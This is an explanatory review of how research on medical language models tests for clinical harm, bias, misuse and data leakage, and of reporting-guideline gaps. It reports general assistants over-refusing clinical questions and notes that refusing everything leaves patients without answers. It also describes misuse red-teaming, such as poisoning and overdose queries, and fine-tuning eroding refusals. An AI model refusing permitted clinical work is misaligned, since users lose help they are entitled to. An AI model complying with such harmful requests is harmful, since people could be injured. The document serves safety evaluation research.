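# How Published Papers on Medical Language Models Test for Safety and Harm

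## How medical language models are made and what a safety test measures

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that predicts which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a passage. It repeats this step to answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. A medical language model is an LLM that developers have trained, fine-tuned or configured for medical use. Doctors and patients use both medical models and general ones like ChatGPT to summarise health records, draft clinical notes, answer health questions and get a second opinion on a treatment. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use LLMs.

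A paper on a medical language model typically reports how many exam questions the model answered correctly. That score doesn't measure whether the model's wrong answers could injure someone, or whether it would help a user who wanted to injure someone. Both risks depend on how the developers trained the model, because it learns to refuse requests and give warnings at one stage of training and can lose those behaviors at another.

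### From raw text to chat assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in a very large body of unlabelled text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the word that actually came next more probable. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits this stage with general language ability and broad knowledge of the world. The resulting raw pretrained model only continues text and has not been trained to decline requests. Given a question about chest pain, it might produce an answer or more questions, as if completing a quiz sheet.

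Two further kinds of training turn the raw model into a chat assistant. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) calls them instruction tuning and alignment. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. In alignment, people or another LLM rank several candidate responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the higher-ranked ones. Safety training usually happens in these same two steps. Some example requests ask for something dangerous and are paired with a refusal, and some rankings put a careful answer above a reckless one.

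The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and pharmacology. Any later training that changes those weights can also change the refusals, even unintentionally.

### Adding the medicine

Ren and colleagues sort the methods for adapting a model to medicine by whether they change its weights. Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all do. Continued pretraining repeats the pretraining stage on medical text. The developers of EHR-R1, one model in the survey, used 3.5 million patient records for it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on medical questions with worked answers. Answers written by doctors are expensive, so many developers have a stronger LLM write them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring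 answers more likely. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense of further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, covers all three methods.

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model by reinforcement learning alone, using 20,000 questions in their main experiments. Half were hard multiple-choice questions, and the model was rewarded for picking the right option. The other half were open-ended questions built from published case reports. Each came with a rubric, a list of clinical points that a good answer should cover, and a second model checked which points the answer included. Training of this kind improves the behaviour that is scored. Behaviour that no rubric covers, such as the response to someone asking for a lethal dose, can change without affecting any of the scores the developers track.

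Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Prompting means writing better instructions. *Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine* (2025), another survey, credits a prompting method called MedPrompt with enabling the general model GPT-4 to outperform specialised fine-tuned models on medical question answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches an outside source, such as a library of treatment guidelines, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that draws on them. Developers can also build agents, which chain several model calls and tools. None of these methods changes the model's safety training, but new instructions or retrieved passages can still alter its answers.

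### What the model started from

Suppose two developers fine-tune on the same medical dataset, one starting from a raw pretrained model and the other from a chat assistant. The raw model had no safety training, so the question is whether the developer added any. The chat assistant did have safety training, but experiments have found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so its medical version may have lost some of the effect. Researchers can check this directly with a before-and-after test, running the same safety test on the chat assistant and on the medical model fine-tuned from it.

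In these papers, "base model" sometimes means a raw pretrained model and sometimes just the model the researchers started from. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for Phi3.5-mini-instruct, a chat assistant. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) uses it for Qwen3-32B, whose name does not include "Base".

HuatuoGPT-3 is the most confusing case because its experiments and its released models seem to start from different kinds of model. The paper's full title includes the phrase "from Base Models", and its controlled experiments do start from a raw base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Before any medical training, that model scored 22.1 on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades open-ended health answers against rubrics written by physicians. But the two models that Chen and colleagues released start from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, which don't carry the Base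 label and scored 43.6 and 55.5 before the medical training. The missing label and higher scores suggest that both were already chat assistants, so they probably had safety training that the medical training could weaken.

Some models fit neither description. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes mixing medical data into the stage that turns Google's general model, Gemma 3, into an assistant. For the smaller MedGemma, Google also mixed medical images into continued pretraining, at 10% of the data by weight. It makes sense to compare MedGemma with the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, which had the same training without the medical additions.

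Developers can also put safety training back, or add their own. *SafeMed-R1* followed its medical fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on 10,000 red-teaming prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) includes safety examples among the rankings it used for alignment. Other training aims to reduce refusals. Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Med42-v2* that general assistants often avoid clinical questions as a precaution, and they trained their model specifically to answer them. This is a reasonable aim, because a clinical tool that declines clinical questions is useless. But training that removes unwanted refusals might also remove wanted ones, and testing is the only way to find out.

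### Four things a safety test can measure

"Safety" in these papers covers at least four different measurements.

Clinical harm is injury that could follow if a patient or clinician acted on the answer to an honest question. For an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, an example that Wu and colleagues use, a good answer includes a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to come back. An answer that prescribes opioids for the pain does harm by commission, and one that leaves out the antibiotic does harm by omission. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in that study. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the two separately, and one model it tested, GPT-5.2, averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission. A test that looked only for dangerous statements would have found little harm in that model's answers.

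A bias test checks whether a model's answers change or worsen with a patient's sex, ethnicity, age or other group when they should not. The usual method is to keep the clinical facts fixed and vary the description of the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues wrote 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions, and gave them to nine LLMs. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that the Chinese model Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

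A misuse test measures whether a model complies with requests made for a harmful purpose. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants prescription drugs without authorisation. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues wrote 1,100 queries on subjects that include covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. They scored each response in four ways: whether it contained unsafe content, whether that content was concrete enough to act on, whether any refusal withheld the dangerous part, and whether the model offered a safe alternative. Separate scores are useful because a model can open with a refusal and then give the dangerous information.

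The remaining measurement is leakage of private data. A model fine-tuned on hospital records may reproduce pieces of them, such as a patient's name beside a diagnosis. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. This improved diagnosis, but the models also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information from those records.

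A good result on one of these measurements does not predict good results on the others, and efforts to reduce clinical harm and misuse can even conflict. A model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal rate on a misuse test but leave every honest patient without an answer. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a "do nothing" comparison carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they evaluated.

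It is not always clear whether a question is honest. The patient questions that Corbeil and colleagues assembled include "Should I stop taking insulin if my blood sugar is low?", which is surely honest, and "I need a prescription for Adderall; can you help?", which may or may not be. They counted a cautious partial answer as safe, so a model did not have to refuse outright. Another team could defensibly have scored the same answers differently, so readers learn little from a bare statement that a model "passed safety testing".

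### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

An invented example shows why exam scores cannot replace safety tests. Two models each answer 1,000 exam questions, and a panel of doctors sorts the wrong answers by what would happen if someone followed them.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong, with minor or no consequences | 95 | 60 |
| Wrong, with severe consequences | 5 | 40 |

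Papers on Model A and Model B would both report 90% accuracy, but Model B makes eight times as many severe errors. Model A's typical mistake is recommending an unnecessary blood test, while Model B sometimes recommends amoxicillin to a patient who has had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin.

The size of the test matters too. If Model A's true rate of severe errors is 5 in 1,000, a test of 100 questions has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of finding none. So a small study that finds no severe errors has not shown that the model makes none. Wu and colleagues similarly object that experts who review a sample of answers can judge those answers but cannot systematically detect rare, severe failures.

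Models with equal exam scores can differ on other measures. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.2 both score 88.9 on Medbullets, a multiple-choice test, but score 62.5 and 52.8 respectively on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to real clinicians' tasks. That benchmark grades the quality of answers and does not count injuries, so this difference does not measure harm. Ren and colleagues likewise found a pronounced gap between exam performance and accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data. Multiple-choice exams also cannot show whether a model would have omitted the right action, because that action is already listed among the options.

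### Counting tests, and demanding them

A systematic review can show how often researchers run tests like these. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* defines this as a review that uses explicit, systematic methods to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. In practice, reviewers publish their search terms, screen every paper the search returns against stated criteria, and record the same facts about each one that qualifies. If they record whether each study measured harmful output, they can count the studies that did.

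The count has a weakness because reviewers can work only from what a paper reports. As *Ten simple rules for developing a reporting appraisal tool* puts it, "readers cannot assess what they cannot see". If a team ran a misuse test but never mentioned it, reviewers cannot distinguish that team from one that ran none.

Reporting guidelines exist to fix that problem. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* describes one as a tool, often a checklist, that sets out the minimum information a paper on a given kind of study should include. Guidelines for medical AI include TRIPOD-LLM, CHART, REFINE and CONSORT-AI. Because they cover what a paper should report, following one doesn't show that the study met any standard of safety testing. Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate LLMs".

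People tend to confuse a demand to run a safety test with a demand to report any test that was run. The first gives an author who ran no test more work to do before publishing. A regulator could make it a condition of approval, and a journal could make it a condition of publication. The second requires nothing of that author, who has no test to report. REFINE's request that authors describe "any safety testing performed" before deployment is of the second kind.

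Some reporting guidelines take a middle course and let authors skip a test if they say so in print and give a reason, which reviewers and readers can then judge. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the CONSORT-AI paper, requires authors who neither planned nor did an analysis of the system's errors to "explain why not". *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* applies the same requirement to the plan for a trial, which is arguably a better time for it because the researchers can still change their minds.

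The published evidence therefore needs to show how often papers on medical language models test for harm and whether anything requires them to do so.

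## Systematic reviews: how many studies test for harm, bias or misuse

In systematic reviews of language models in medicine, most studies measure accuracy and only a minority measure harm or bias. That minority ranges from about 3% to 38% of studies across the reviews, and much of the spread comes from what each team of reviewers chose to count. No team published a separate figure for misuse tests.

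To produce such a figure, reviewers need a coding scheme, which is a set of categories and rules for sorting papers into them. A paper counts as having tested for harm only if the scheme has a category that fits and the test appears in the part of the paper the reviewers read.

### Accuracy

In a JAMA review, Bedi and colleagues found 519 studies from January 2022 to 19 February 2024 that evaluated LLMs on healthcare tasks. They labelled each study with one or more "dimensions of evaluation" from a fixed list. Accuracy applied to 95.4% of the studies, while the combined label for fairness, bias and toxicity applied to 15.8%, or about 82 studies. Only about 5% of the studies used data from the care of real patients. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and invented cases.

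The list had no label for clinical harm. If doctors in one of these studies rated how dangerous each answer was, the nearest label was toxicity, which in AI research usually refers to abusive or offensive language. The 15.8% therefore doesn't measure how many studies tested for harm, and readers cannot split it into bias and toxicity. It may also be an undercount, because the reviewers worked mostly from titles and abstracts, and abstracts often omit secondary measurements.

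A second large review, *A systematic review of large language model (LLM) evaluations in clinical medicine* (Shool, Adimi and colleagues, 2025), searched five databases on 15 January 2025 and included 761 studies. It recorded each measure under the name used in the paper instead of applying a fixed list. This produced 2,239 entries, of which 419 were "accuracy". If each of those 419 came from a different study, 55% of the studies measured accuracy.

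That is far below the 95.4% in the JAMA review, but the two figures probably reflect similar testing practices. Shool and colleagues listed "correctness" (34 entries), "performance" (34) and "sensitivity" (31) separately from accuracy, whereas a reviewer using a broad accuracy label would group most of those together. Copying each paper's own terms avoids miscategorizing studies, but it also splits one idea among many names, which makes rarer ideas more likely to be missed.

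### Harmful answers

Shool and colleagues listed 21 entries for safety, so at most 2.8% of the 761 studies used that word for something they measured. They named only the 16 most frequent measurements, and harm is not among them. A paper that rated "potential for harm" or "dangerous advice" therefore does not appear under those terms in the published totals.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of studies that test for harm. It includes only studies that reported at least one numerical result convertible to a common scale. Matsuoka and colleagues sorted the results into domains from the AI Guidelines for Business, a framework issued by two Japanese government ministries. Of the 247 studies, 143 (57.9%) reported a score for accuracy, 23 (9.3%) for "control of harmful information", two for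 privacy protection and none for security.

These two reviews are not independent. Both report the same search date, the same 25,156 records, the same number of exclusions at each step and the same 761 studies, which Matsuoka and colleagues then cut to 247. Their agreement that few studies measure safety is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reviews would be. They report nearly the same share for accuracy (55% and 58%) but quite different shares for the measurements nearest to clinical harm (3% and 9%). Since the search and its date were the same, that difference must come from the cut to 247 studies or from the coding.

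The later review's keyword list assigns "harm" to the domain with 23 studies and "safety" to a separate domain, "safety (overall)". The count of 23 therefore leaves out any studies that called their harm ratings "safety scores", as some probably did. The paper gives no count for the second domain, although its discussion describes safety as "almost entirely absent" from the literature.

The cut to 247 studies removed 514 that had no original numerical evaluation or that the reviewers could not score reliably. This could have raised or lowered the share, because it would have excluded both papers in which doctors described a chatbot's dangerous answers in prose and papers that discussed accuracy without a usable number.

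GPT-5 mini, a language model, sorted the measurements into domains. Matsuoka and colleagues ran an automated check and found that 98.9% of 3,646 extracted values were in the domain implied by the metric's name. This shows that the sorting followed its rules consistently, but not that the rules were sensible, because a rule that always sent a measurement to the wrong domain would also pass. The researchers acknowledge that nobody compared the results with independent human coding.

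A scoping review of a narrower field, systems that fetch outside documents before answering, found a much higher figure. Scoping reviews map how a field does its research and usually do not grade the individual studies. For *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) searched for papers from January 2024 to 14 May 2026. They included 157, and 45 of those (28.7%) had a "formal safety-related evaluation".

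Their definition is the clearest in these reviews. To count, a study had to formally assess safety, harm or something comparable as an outcome. A general discussion of risk did not count, nor did accuracy alone. One reviewer read each paper in full and recorded what it contained, and a second checked every entry against the text.

They also sorted the 45 studies by the main kind of safety evaluation in each:

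| Main kind of safety evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Ratings of safety, harm or clinical risk by experts, users or another LLM | 22 |
| Specific clinical dangers, such as unsafe drug combinations or sending an urgent patient to a slower queue | 10 |
| Invented or unsupported statements, treated as a safety problem | 6 |
| Safeguards against harmful content, crises, adversarial prompts or misuse | 5 |
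| Public-health misinformation | 2 |

The third and fifth groups are closer to tests of truthfulness than to tests of injury. Without them, the count falls to 37 studies, or 24%. That is more than twice the 9% that Matsuoka and colleagues found, perhaps because the definition is wider, the papers are newer, and the reviewers read whole papers. Another possible reason is that the search favoured papers about safety, since it required at least one term from a list related to evaluation that included "hallucination" and "safety". Zhao and colleagues set this requirement to find papers that described their evaluation methods.

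*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies, found in a search on 27 October 2023, of chatbots that summarised medical evidence or gave health advice. It found that 44 studies (32.1%) "addressed" the patient safety implications of using chatbots in care, 45 addressed ethics and 22 addressed the lack of regulation. The 32.1% figure looks similar to the previous one but measures something different. The review later informed CHART, a reporting guideline for studies of this type.

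Addressing safety here means writing about it. A closing paragraph that warned patients not to rely on ChatGPT would apparently have been enough, even if no one had checked any answers for danger. The 32% therefore can't be compared with the other figures as a rate of testing. The more informative number is the 61 studies (44.5%) that mentioned none of the three subjects, although every study in the review concerned a chatbot that gave medical information or advice.

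Huo and colleagues also recorded how the studies decided whether an answer was good. In 89 of the 137 (65%), the investigators relied on their own judgement and cited no guideline, textbook or other reference. If two doctors rated an answer's safety this way, most of these reviews would count the rating as a test for harm, but readers would have little means of checking it.

### Bias between groups of patients

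Reviewers can calculate the share of studies that test for bias only if they also count the studies that don't, and many reviews omit this count. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that bias was pervasive, most often by race, ethnicity or gender. But it included only studies that had investigated bias and excluded any that looked solely at accuracy, so it can't show what share of studies test for bias.

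Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, searched for papers from 2017 to June 2025 and included 278 studies that explicitly assessed bias. They separately recorded 757 that met every other condition but reported no bias assessment. Of these 1,035 studies, 27% tested for bias, mostly by gender, race or ethnicity, and age. Because this review counted both groups, its design suits the question better than any other here.

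The result has appeared only as a conference abstract, and its numbers are inconsistent. It says the team screened the titles and abstracts of "more than 1,800" records and then assessed 3,664 full papers, but the second number can't be larger than the first. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026), a protocol from the same group, reports that the June 2025 search produced 15,976 records after duplicates were removed. That is enough to yield 3,664 full papers, so "more than 1,800" is probably the mistake. Nobody outside the group can tell whether the counts of 278 and 757 are also wrong.

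The breakdown by specialty also casts doubt on the 27% figure. The abstract reports bias assessments in 21 of 180 psychiatry studies (11.7%), 7 of 107 in radiology (6.5%) and 5 of 51 in oncology (9.8%), all far below 27%. If the specialties don't overlap, they account for 33 bias assessments in 338 studies, and the other 697 studies would need a rate of about 35% to bring the overall rate to 27%. This is possible, since computer scientists who study bias may well test models on general medical questions that belong to no specialty. But the abstract doesn't explain the difference, so the 27% is best treated as provisional.

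It may also be somewhat too high. Under the protocol, papers had to mention an LLM, healthcare and at least one term from a list that included bias, fairness, accuracy, ethics and hallucination. Every paper on bias would meet the last requirement, which would exclude only papers that used none of the listed terms. Since most evaluations mention accuracy somewhere, the effect is probably modest. The full review, which Rao and colleagues expected to submit in late November 2026, should resolve most of these questions.

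A smaller review, *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), found a similar share. Of the 78 studies it included from January 2019 to April 2026, 18 (23%) reported a bias analysis. Its search terms also included "bias", "fairness" and "safety", and it accepted structured conceptual frameworks as well as experiments. It found that 26 studies (33%) described how they handled privacy or data. Matsuoka and colleagues counted only two privacy studies, but their count was of studies that measured privacy with a score, not those that described it in the text.

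The highest figure for bias is the least reliable. Matsuoka and colleagues put 93 of their 247 studies (37.7%) in a domain called "fairness and inclusiveness", which has the keywords "bias", "fair", "acceptability", "concise" and "comprehensive". A study in which doctors rated whether ChatGPT's answers about cataracts were concise would count as a study of fairness, even if no patient's sex, age or ethnicity appeared in it.

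In the larger pool of 761 studies, Shool and colleagues found 47 entries for "comprehensiveness", but neither bias nor fairness was common enough to make their list of 16. It is therefore likely that many of the 93 studies, perhaps most, did not compare groups of patients at all. The average score in this domain was 0.58 out of 1, the lowest of any, from which the later paper concludes that models "still struggle considerably to generate equitable and inclusive outputs". A low average could equally mean that the answers were long-winded or incomplete.

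### Misuse

None of these reviews reports how many studies tested for misuse. Several come close, but they combine misuse with something else.

Matsuoka and colleagues include "misuse" as a keyword in a domain called "prevention of misinformation", which contains 44 studies. The domain's other keywords, "misinformation", "usefulness", "relevance" and "reliability", are common in medical evaluations. In the larger pool, Shool and colleagues found 46 entries for reliability and 43 for relevancy. So a study could be included in this domain because doctors had rated the relevance of a chatbot's advice on back pain. All 44 studies might be of that kind, and the paper gives no way to check.

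The closest available count of misuse tests comes from Zhao and colleagues, who classed five of 157 studies (3%) under safeguards against harmful content, crises, adversarial prompts or misuse. Some or all of the five may concern crisis safeguards, such as whether a mental-health chatbot responds properly to someone who mentions suicide. That is important to test, but it differs from misuse because the user doesn't want to harm anyone else and may be making an honest request. The number of studies that test for misuse could also be higher than five, because the reviewers assigned each study to one main group. A paper that mainly rated clinical risk but also ran a few misuse prompts would be counted in another group.

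The JAMA review's shared label includes toxicity, but toxicity tests are a poor substitute for misuse tests. A model can politely explain how to poison a relative, and a test for abusive wording would not flag the answer. Gupta and colleagues mention red teaming, but describe it as a way to draw out biased responses.

Researchers have tested for misuse, even though the reviews' coding schemes have no category for it. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, reports such tests. Reviewers may have left misuse out because they rarely saw a test for it, or because they did not think to look. The published counts are consistent with both explanations. The counts also do not cover before-and-after tests, since none of the coding schemes has a category for them.

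### Why the percentages disagree

The number of studies counted as testing for harm, bias or misuse depends heavily on how reviewers code them. In a hypothetical example, three surgeons ask ChatGPT 50 questions about knee replacement and rate each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, conciseness and potential harm. Their paper ends with a paragraph warning patients not to rely on chatbots.

The JAMA review would give this study the accuracy label and probably nothing under fairness, bias and toxicity. Shool and colleagues would record three phrases, and "potential harm" would be too rare to appear in the published list. Matsuoka and colleagues would count the study under accuracy and harm, and also under fairness because of the conciseness rating. Huo and colleagues would credit it with addressing patient safety because of its last paragraph, even without the harm ratings. Gupta and colleagues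 would count it among the studies with no bias assessment. If the chatbot had retrieved documents before answering, Zhao and colleagues would count the study as a formal safety evaluation.

Every one of those decisions follows the reviewers' own rules. The figures below therefore answer different questions, and averaging them would be meaningless.

| Review | Search ended | Studies | What the reviewers counted | Result |
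|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | October 2023 | 137 | Discussion of patient safety | 44 (32%) |
| Bedi and colleagues | February 2024 | 519 | Fairness, bias or toxicity, as one label | about 82 (16%) |
| Shool and colleagues | January 2025 | 761 | Entries for the word "safety" | 21 (at most 3%) |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | January 2025 | 247 | A numerical score for harm | 23 (9%) |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | January 2025 | 247 | A numerical score for fairness, including conciseness | 93 (38%) |
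| Gupta and colleagues | June 2025 | 1,035 | An explicit bias assessment | 278 (27%) |
| Ferreira and Rosa | April 2026 | 78 | A reported bias analysis | 18 (23%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | May 2026 | 157 | Safety or harm as a formal outcome | 45 (29%) |

The two reviews that counted bias separately, and used the word in roughly its ordinary sense, found that 23% and 27% of studies tested for it. Both searches favoured papers about bias, so the share in the whole literature may be lower. There is less evidence on clinical harm. The 9% figure probably misses studies that used the word "safety", and the 24% to 29% range comes from one technical subfield. A reasonable estimate is that between a twentieth and a third of studies measure harm in some form, but a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

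### How old the evidence is

Reviews are published long after their searches end. Matsuoka and colleagues ended their search in January 2025 and published in August 2026, so as of December 2026 the newest paper they could have included is almost two years old. Huo and colleagues published about 15 months after their search.

Of the 761 studies that Shool and colleagues collected, 160 appeared in 2023 and 557 in 2024. They most often tested ChatGPT, in various versions, and GPT-4. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, appear in only two or three records each. Any safety findings in these studies come from systems that developers have since replaced.

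The literature has also grown. Rao and colleagues found 15,976 records when they searched in June 2025 and 41,143 when they repeated the search a year later. Many of those records will prove irrelevant, but a count that stops in early 2025 still covers only a fraction of what researchers have now published.

The table doesn't establish that harm testing became more common, although the figures rise from 3% or 9% in January 2025 to 29% in May 2026. The latest review differs from the earlier ones in its field, its definition and its search terms, and any of these could produce the increase without a change in what researchers do. To measure a trend, one team would need to apply the same coding scheme to papers from successive years. Rao and colleagues may be able to do this for bias, because they are applying the same eligibility criteria to the papers from both searches.

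### Whether every study needs a safety test

Any of these low percentages may be appropriate if many of the studies counted had no need for the test. For example, a program that copies tumour sizes from pathology reports into a spreadsheet does not converse with anyone, so testing it for toxic language would be pointless. If the pool contains many such studies, the denominator should include only those for which the test makes sense.

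The objection has some merit, because much of this literature consists of exams. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a scoping review of 142 articles from the first nine months of 2023, found that 53 (37.3%) gave the model test questions. In the JAMA review, 44.5% of studies assessed medical knowledge, typically with licensing exams. A multiple-choice exam gives researchers little opportunity to test for bias and none to test for misuse.

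None of the reviews reports its safety figures separately for the studies that needed a safety test. We can still work out how much difference the objection could make by assuming whatever favours it most in each case.

About 231 studies in the JAMA review assessed medical knowledge, and excluding them leaves 288. Even if all 82 studies with the fairness, bias and toxicity label were among those 288, their share would rise from 16% to 28%, and more than 200 studies of diagnosis, patient education and other tasks would still lack such a test.

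Clinical question answering, where a wrong answer can hurt someone, was the task in 89 of the 157 studies of retrieval systems. Even if all 45 safety evaluations came from that group, only about half of those studies would have evaluated safety. Some of the 45 must belong to other tasks, such as decision support, so the true share is likely to be lower.

The need for safety testing is also hard to dispute when a model is intended for patients. Shool and colleagues recorded the intended audience of each study, and patients account for 260 of the 976 entries. If each entry is a different study and all 21 entries for "safety" fall among those 260, then 8% of the studies aimed at patients measured something labelled safety. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies, all of which tested chatbots on medical evidence or advice, so safety was relevant to every one. Two thirds of them did not discuss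 patient safety.

So a better denominator might double some of the percentages or triple the smallest one, but even on these generous assumptions, none exceeds about 50%.

The objection is stronger for some tests than for others. The program that reads pathology reports needs no toxicity test, but it could cause clinical harm by leaving out a second tumour, or show bias by making more mistakes with notes about patients who speak through an interpreter. If its developers fine-tuned it on hospital records, it could also leak them. Such a study can reasonably skip particular tests but not all of them, so for a fair count a reviewer would have to decide which tests applied to each paper. No team has done that, perhaps because it would take a great deal of judgement across hundreds of papers.

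One could also object that reviews count papers, although a tendency to comply with harmful requests is a property of the model. On this view, a low percentage of papers that test for misuse is compatible with adequate testing. For example, ChatGPT without a version number accounts for 242 of the entries that Shool and colleagues collected. The researchers who used it did not each need to test whether it would help a poisoner, because one thorough misuse test of each version would have been enough for all of them.

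It seems reasonable for a study of a widely used general assistant to rely on earlier tests for misuse. Relying on earlier tests is less convincing for clinical harm, which depends on the questions asked. A test of ChatGPT's advice on insulin provides little evidence about its advice after knee surgery. Misuse tests of the original assistant also don't cover a version whose weights developers have changed.

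The reviews include few chat assistants fine-tuned on medical data. Shool and colleagues counted 1,534 instances of a model being evaluated, of which only 99 (6.5%) involved medical models. HuatuoGPT and Meditron were the most frequent of these, with ten instances each. In the review by Huo and colleagues, 135 of the 137 studies tested ChatGPT. Ferreira and Rosa found a larger share, with 14 fine-tuned models among 78 studies, but did not report how many of the 14 had a bias analysis. The percentages in these reviews mostly describe clinicians trying out a general chatbot that someone else had built and tested. The reviews give no separate rate for developers who fine-tune a chat assistant on medical data and publish the result.

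## What TRIPOD-LLM asks of a model fine-tuned from a chat assistant

TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline for any study that develops, tunes, prompts or evaluates an LLM for healthcare, including studies that fine-tune a chat assistant on medical data. But no item in its checklist mentions harmful output, refusals, misuse or testing the model before and after fine-tuning, so a team can complete every applicable item without telling readers whether it looked for harm.

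### How the panel chose the items

The original TRIPOD checklist, from 2015, was for papers on prediction models, which use facts about a patient to estimate the chance of a disease or an outcome. TRIPOD+AI updated it for machine learning in 2024, and Gallifant and colleagues published the extension for LLMs in January 2025. This history may explain some of the gaps. A model that only outputs a probability of death in hospital can't refuse a request or help someone poison another person, so the older checklists didn't need to cover either.

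Two members of the team drafted a list of candidate items, which a steering group and an expert panel expanded to 64. The team then ran an "expedited" Delphi survey. In a Delphi survey, experts rate proposals anonymously, usually over several rounds, until their views converge, but the paper describes only one round. Of the 56 people invited, 26 answered between 1 March and 23 April 2024. Respondents could name more than one main field of work, and 20 named AI, clinical informatics or a related field, while 14 named healthcare.

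Respondents rated each item on a four-step scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". In online meetings on 22 and 24 April, the panel discussed every item that fewer than half had rated essential, and reached agreement on each one. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of the process may have limited the consensus and the range of opinions it reflects. They published transcripts of the meetings, so anyone can check whether the panel considered an item on harmful output and dropped it.

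### How the modules work

TRIPOD-LLM counts 19 main items and 50 subitems, although its published table has 49 lines. Authors choose one or more research designs and one or more tasks, then answer only the lines that apply, as shown by codes beside each line. The four designs are developing a model, proposing a new method, evaluating a model, and evaluating one in a healthcare setting. The nine tasks include classification, summarization and machine translation. Of the 49 lines, 28 apply to every study. Others are narrower, such as the line on preparing text for summarization, which applies only to studies of summarization.

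The modules let authors skip items that don't apply to their study. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (2026) compared the answers of three existing models with the views of an expert panel on 166 statements. It used the evaluation module and marked the items on development and fine-tuning "not applicable", which is reasonable because the study only put questions to models built by others.

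TRIPOD-LLM has no checklist items specifically for chatbots. It lists "conversational agent" as one of its nine tasks, with a definition and an example, but the task has no code in the item table, so choosing it adds nothing to the checklist. Item 7a, which covers the quality of generated text, is coded for five other tasks. Because the categories overlap, researchers reporting on a chatbot can also choose "long-form question-answering", which makes 7a apply. Gallifant and colleagues don't explain the missing code, but they refer readers to CHART as a complementary guideline for chatbots, which might be why they wrote no chatbot items of their own.

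### The items closest to safety

The word "harmlessness" appears once in the checklist, in item 6b. This item asks developers to report the model's architecture, training, fine-tuning and alignment, including alignment goals such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Readers of a full answer would learn whether the starting model had safety training and whether the medical team added any, but not whether that training still works. Authors could truthfully write that the original developers aligned the assistant for harmlessness even if medical fine-tuning had since removed most of its refusals.

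A note under the table makes 6b easier to satisfy by letting authors who use an existing LLM cite whatever its original developers published, or state that the information is not available. One reference is therefore enough for the chat assistant's own safety training.

Under item 11, studies that used instruction tuning or alignment should report the instructions, data and interface used for evaluation, and who did the evaluating. Fine-tuning on medical questions with written answers fits the guideline's definition of instruction tuning, so the item should apply to most medical chat models. But Gallifant and colleagues also published an example checklist for NYUTron, a hospital prediction model. According to the Korean translation, *TRIPOD-LLM 지침*, item 11 did not apply because NYUTron's developers had fine-tuned it only for its target tasks. That makes sense for a model that outputs probabilities.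 The developer of a model that answers medical questions might claim the same exemption, with less justification. Even when item 11 does apply, authors can complete it without reporting whether fine-tuning weakened the chat assistant's original alignment.

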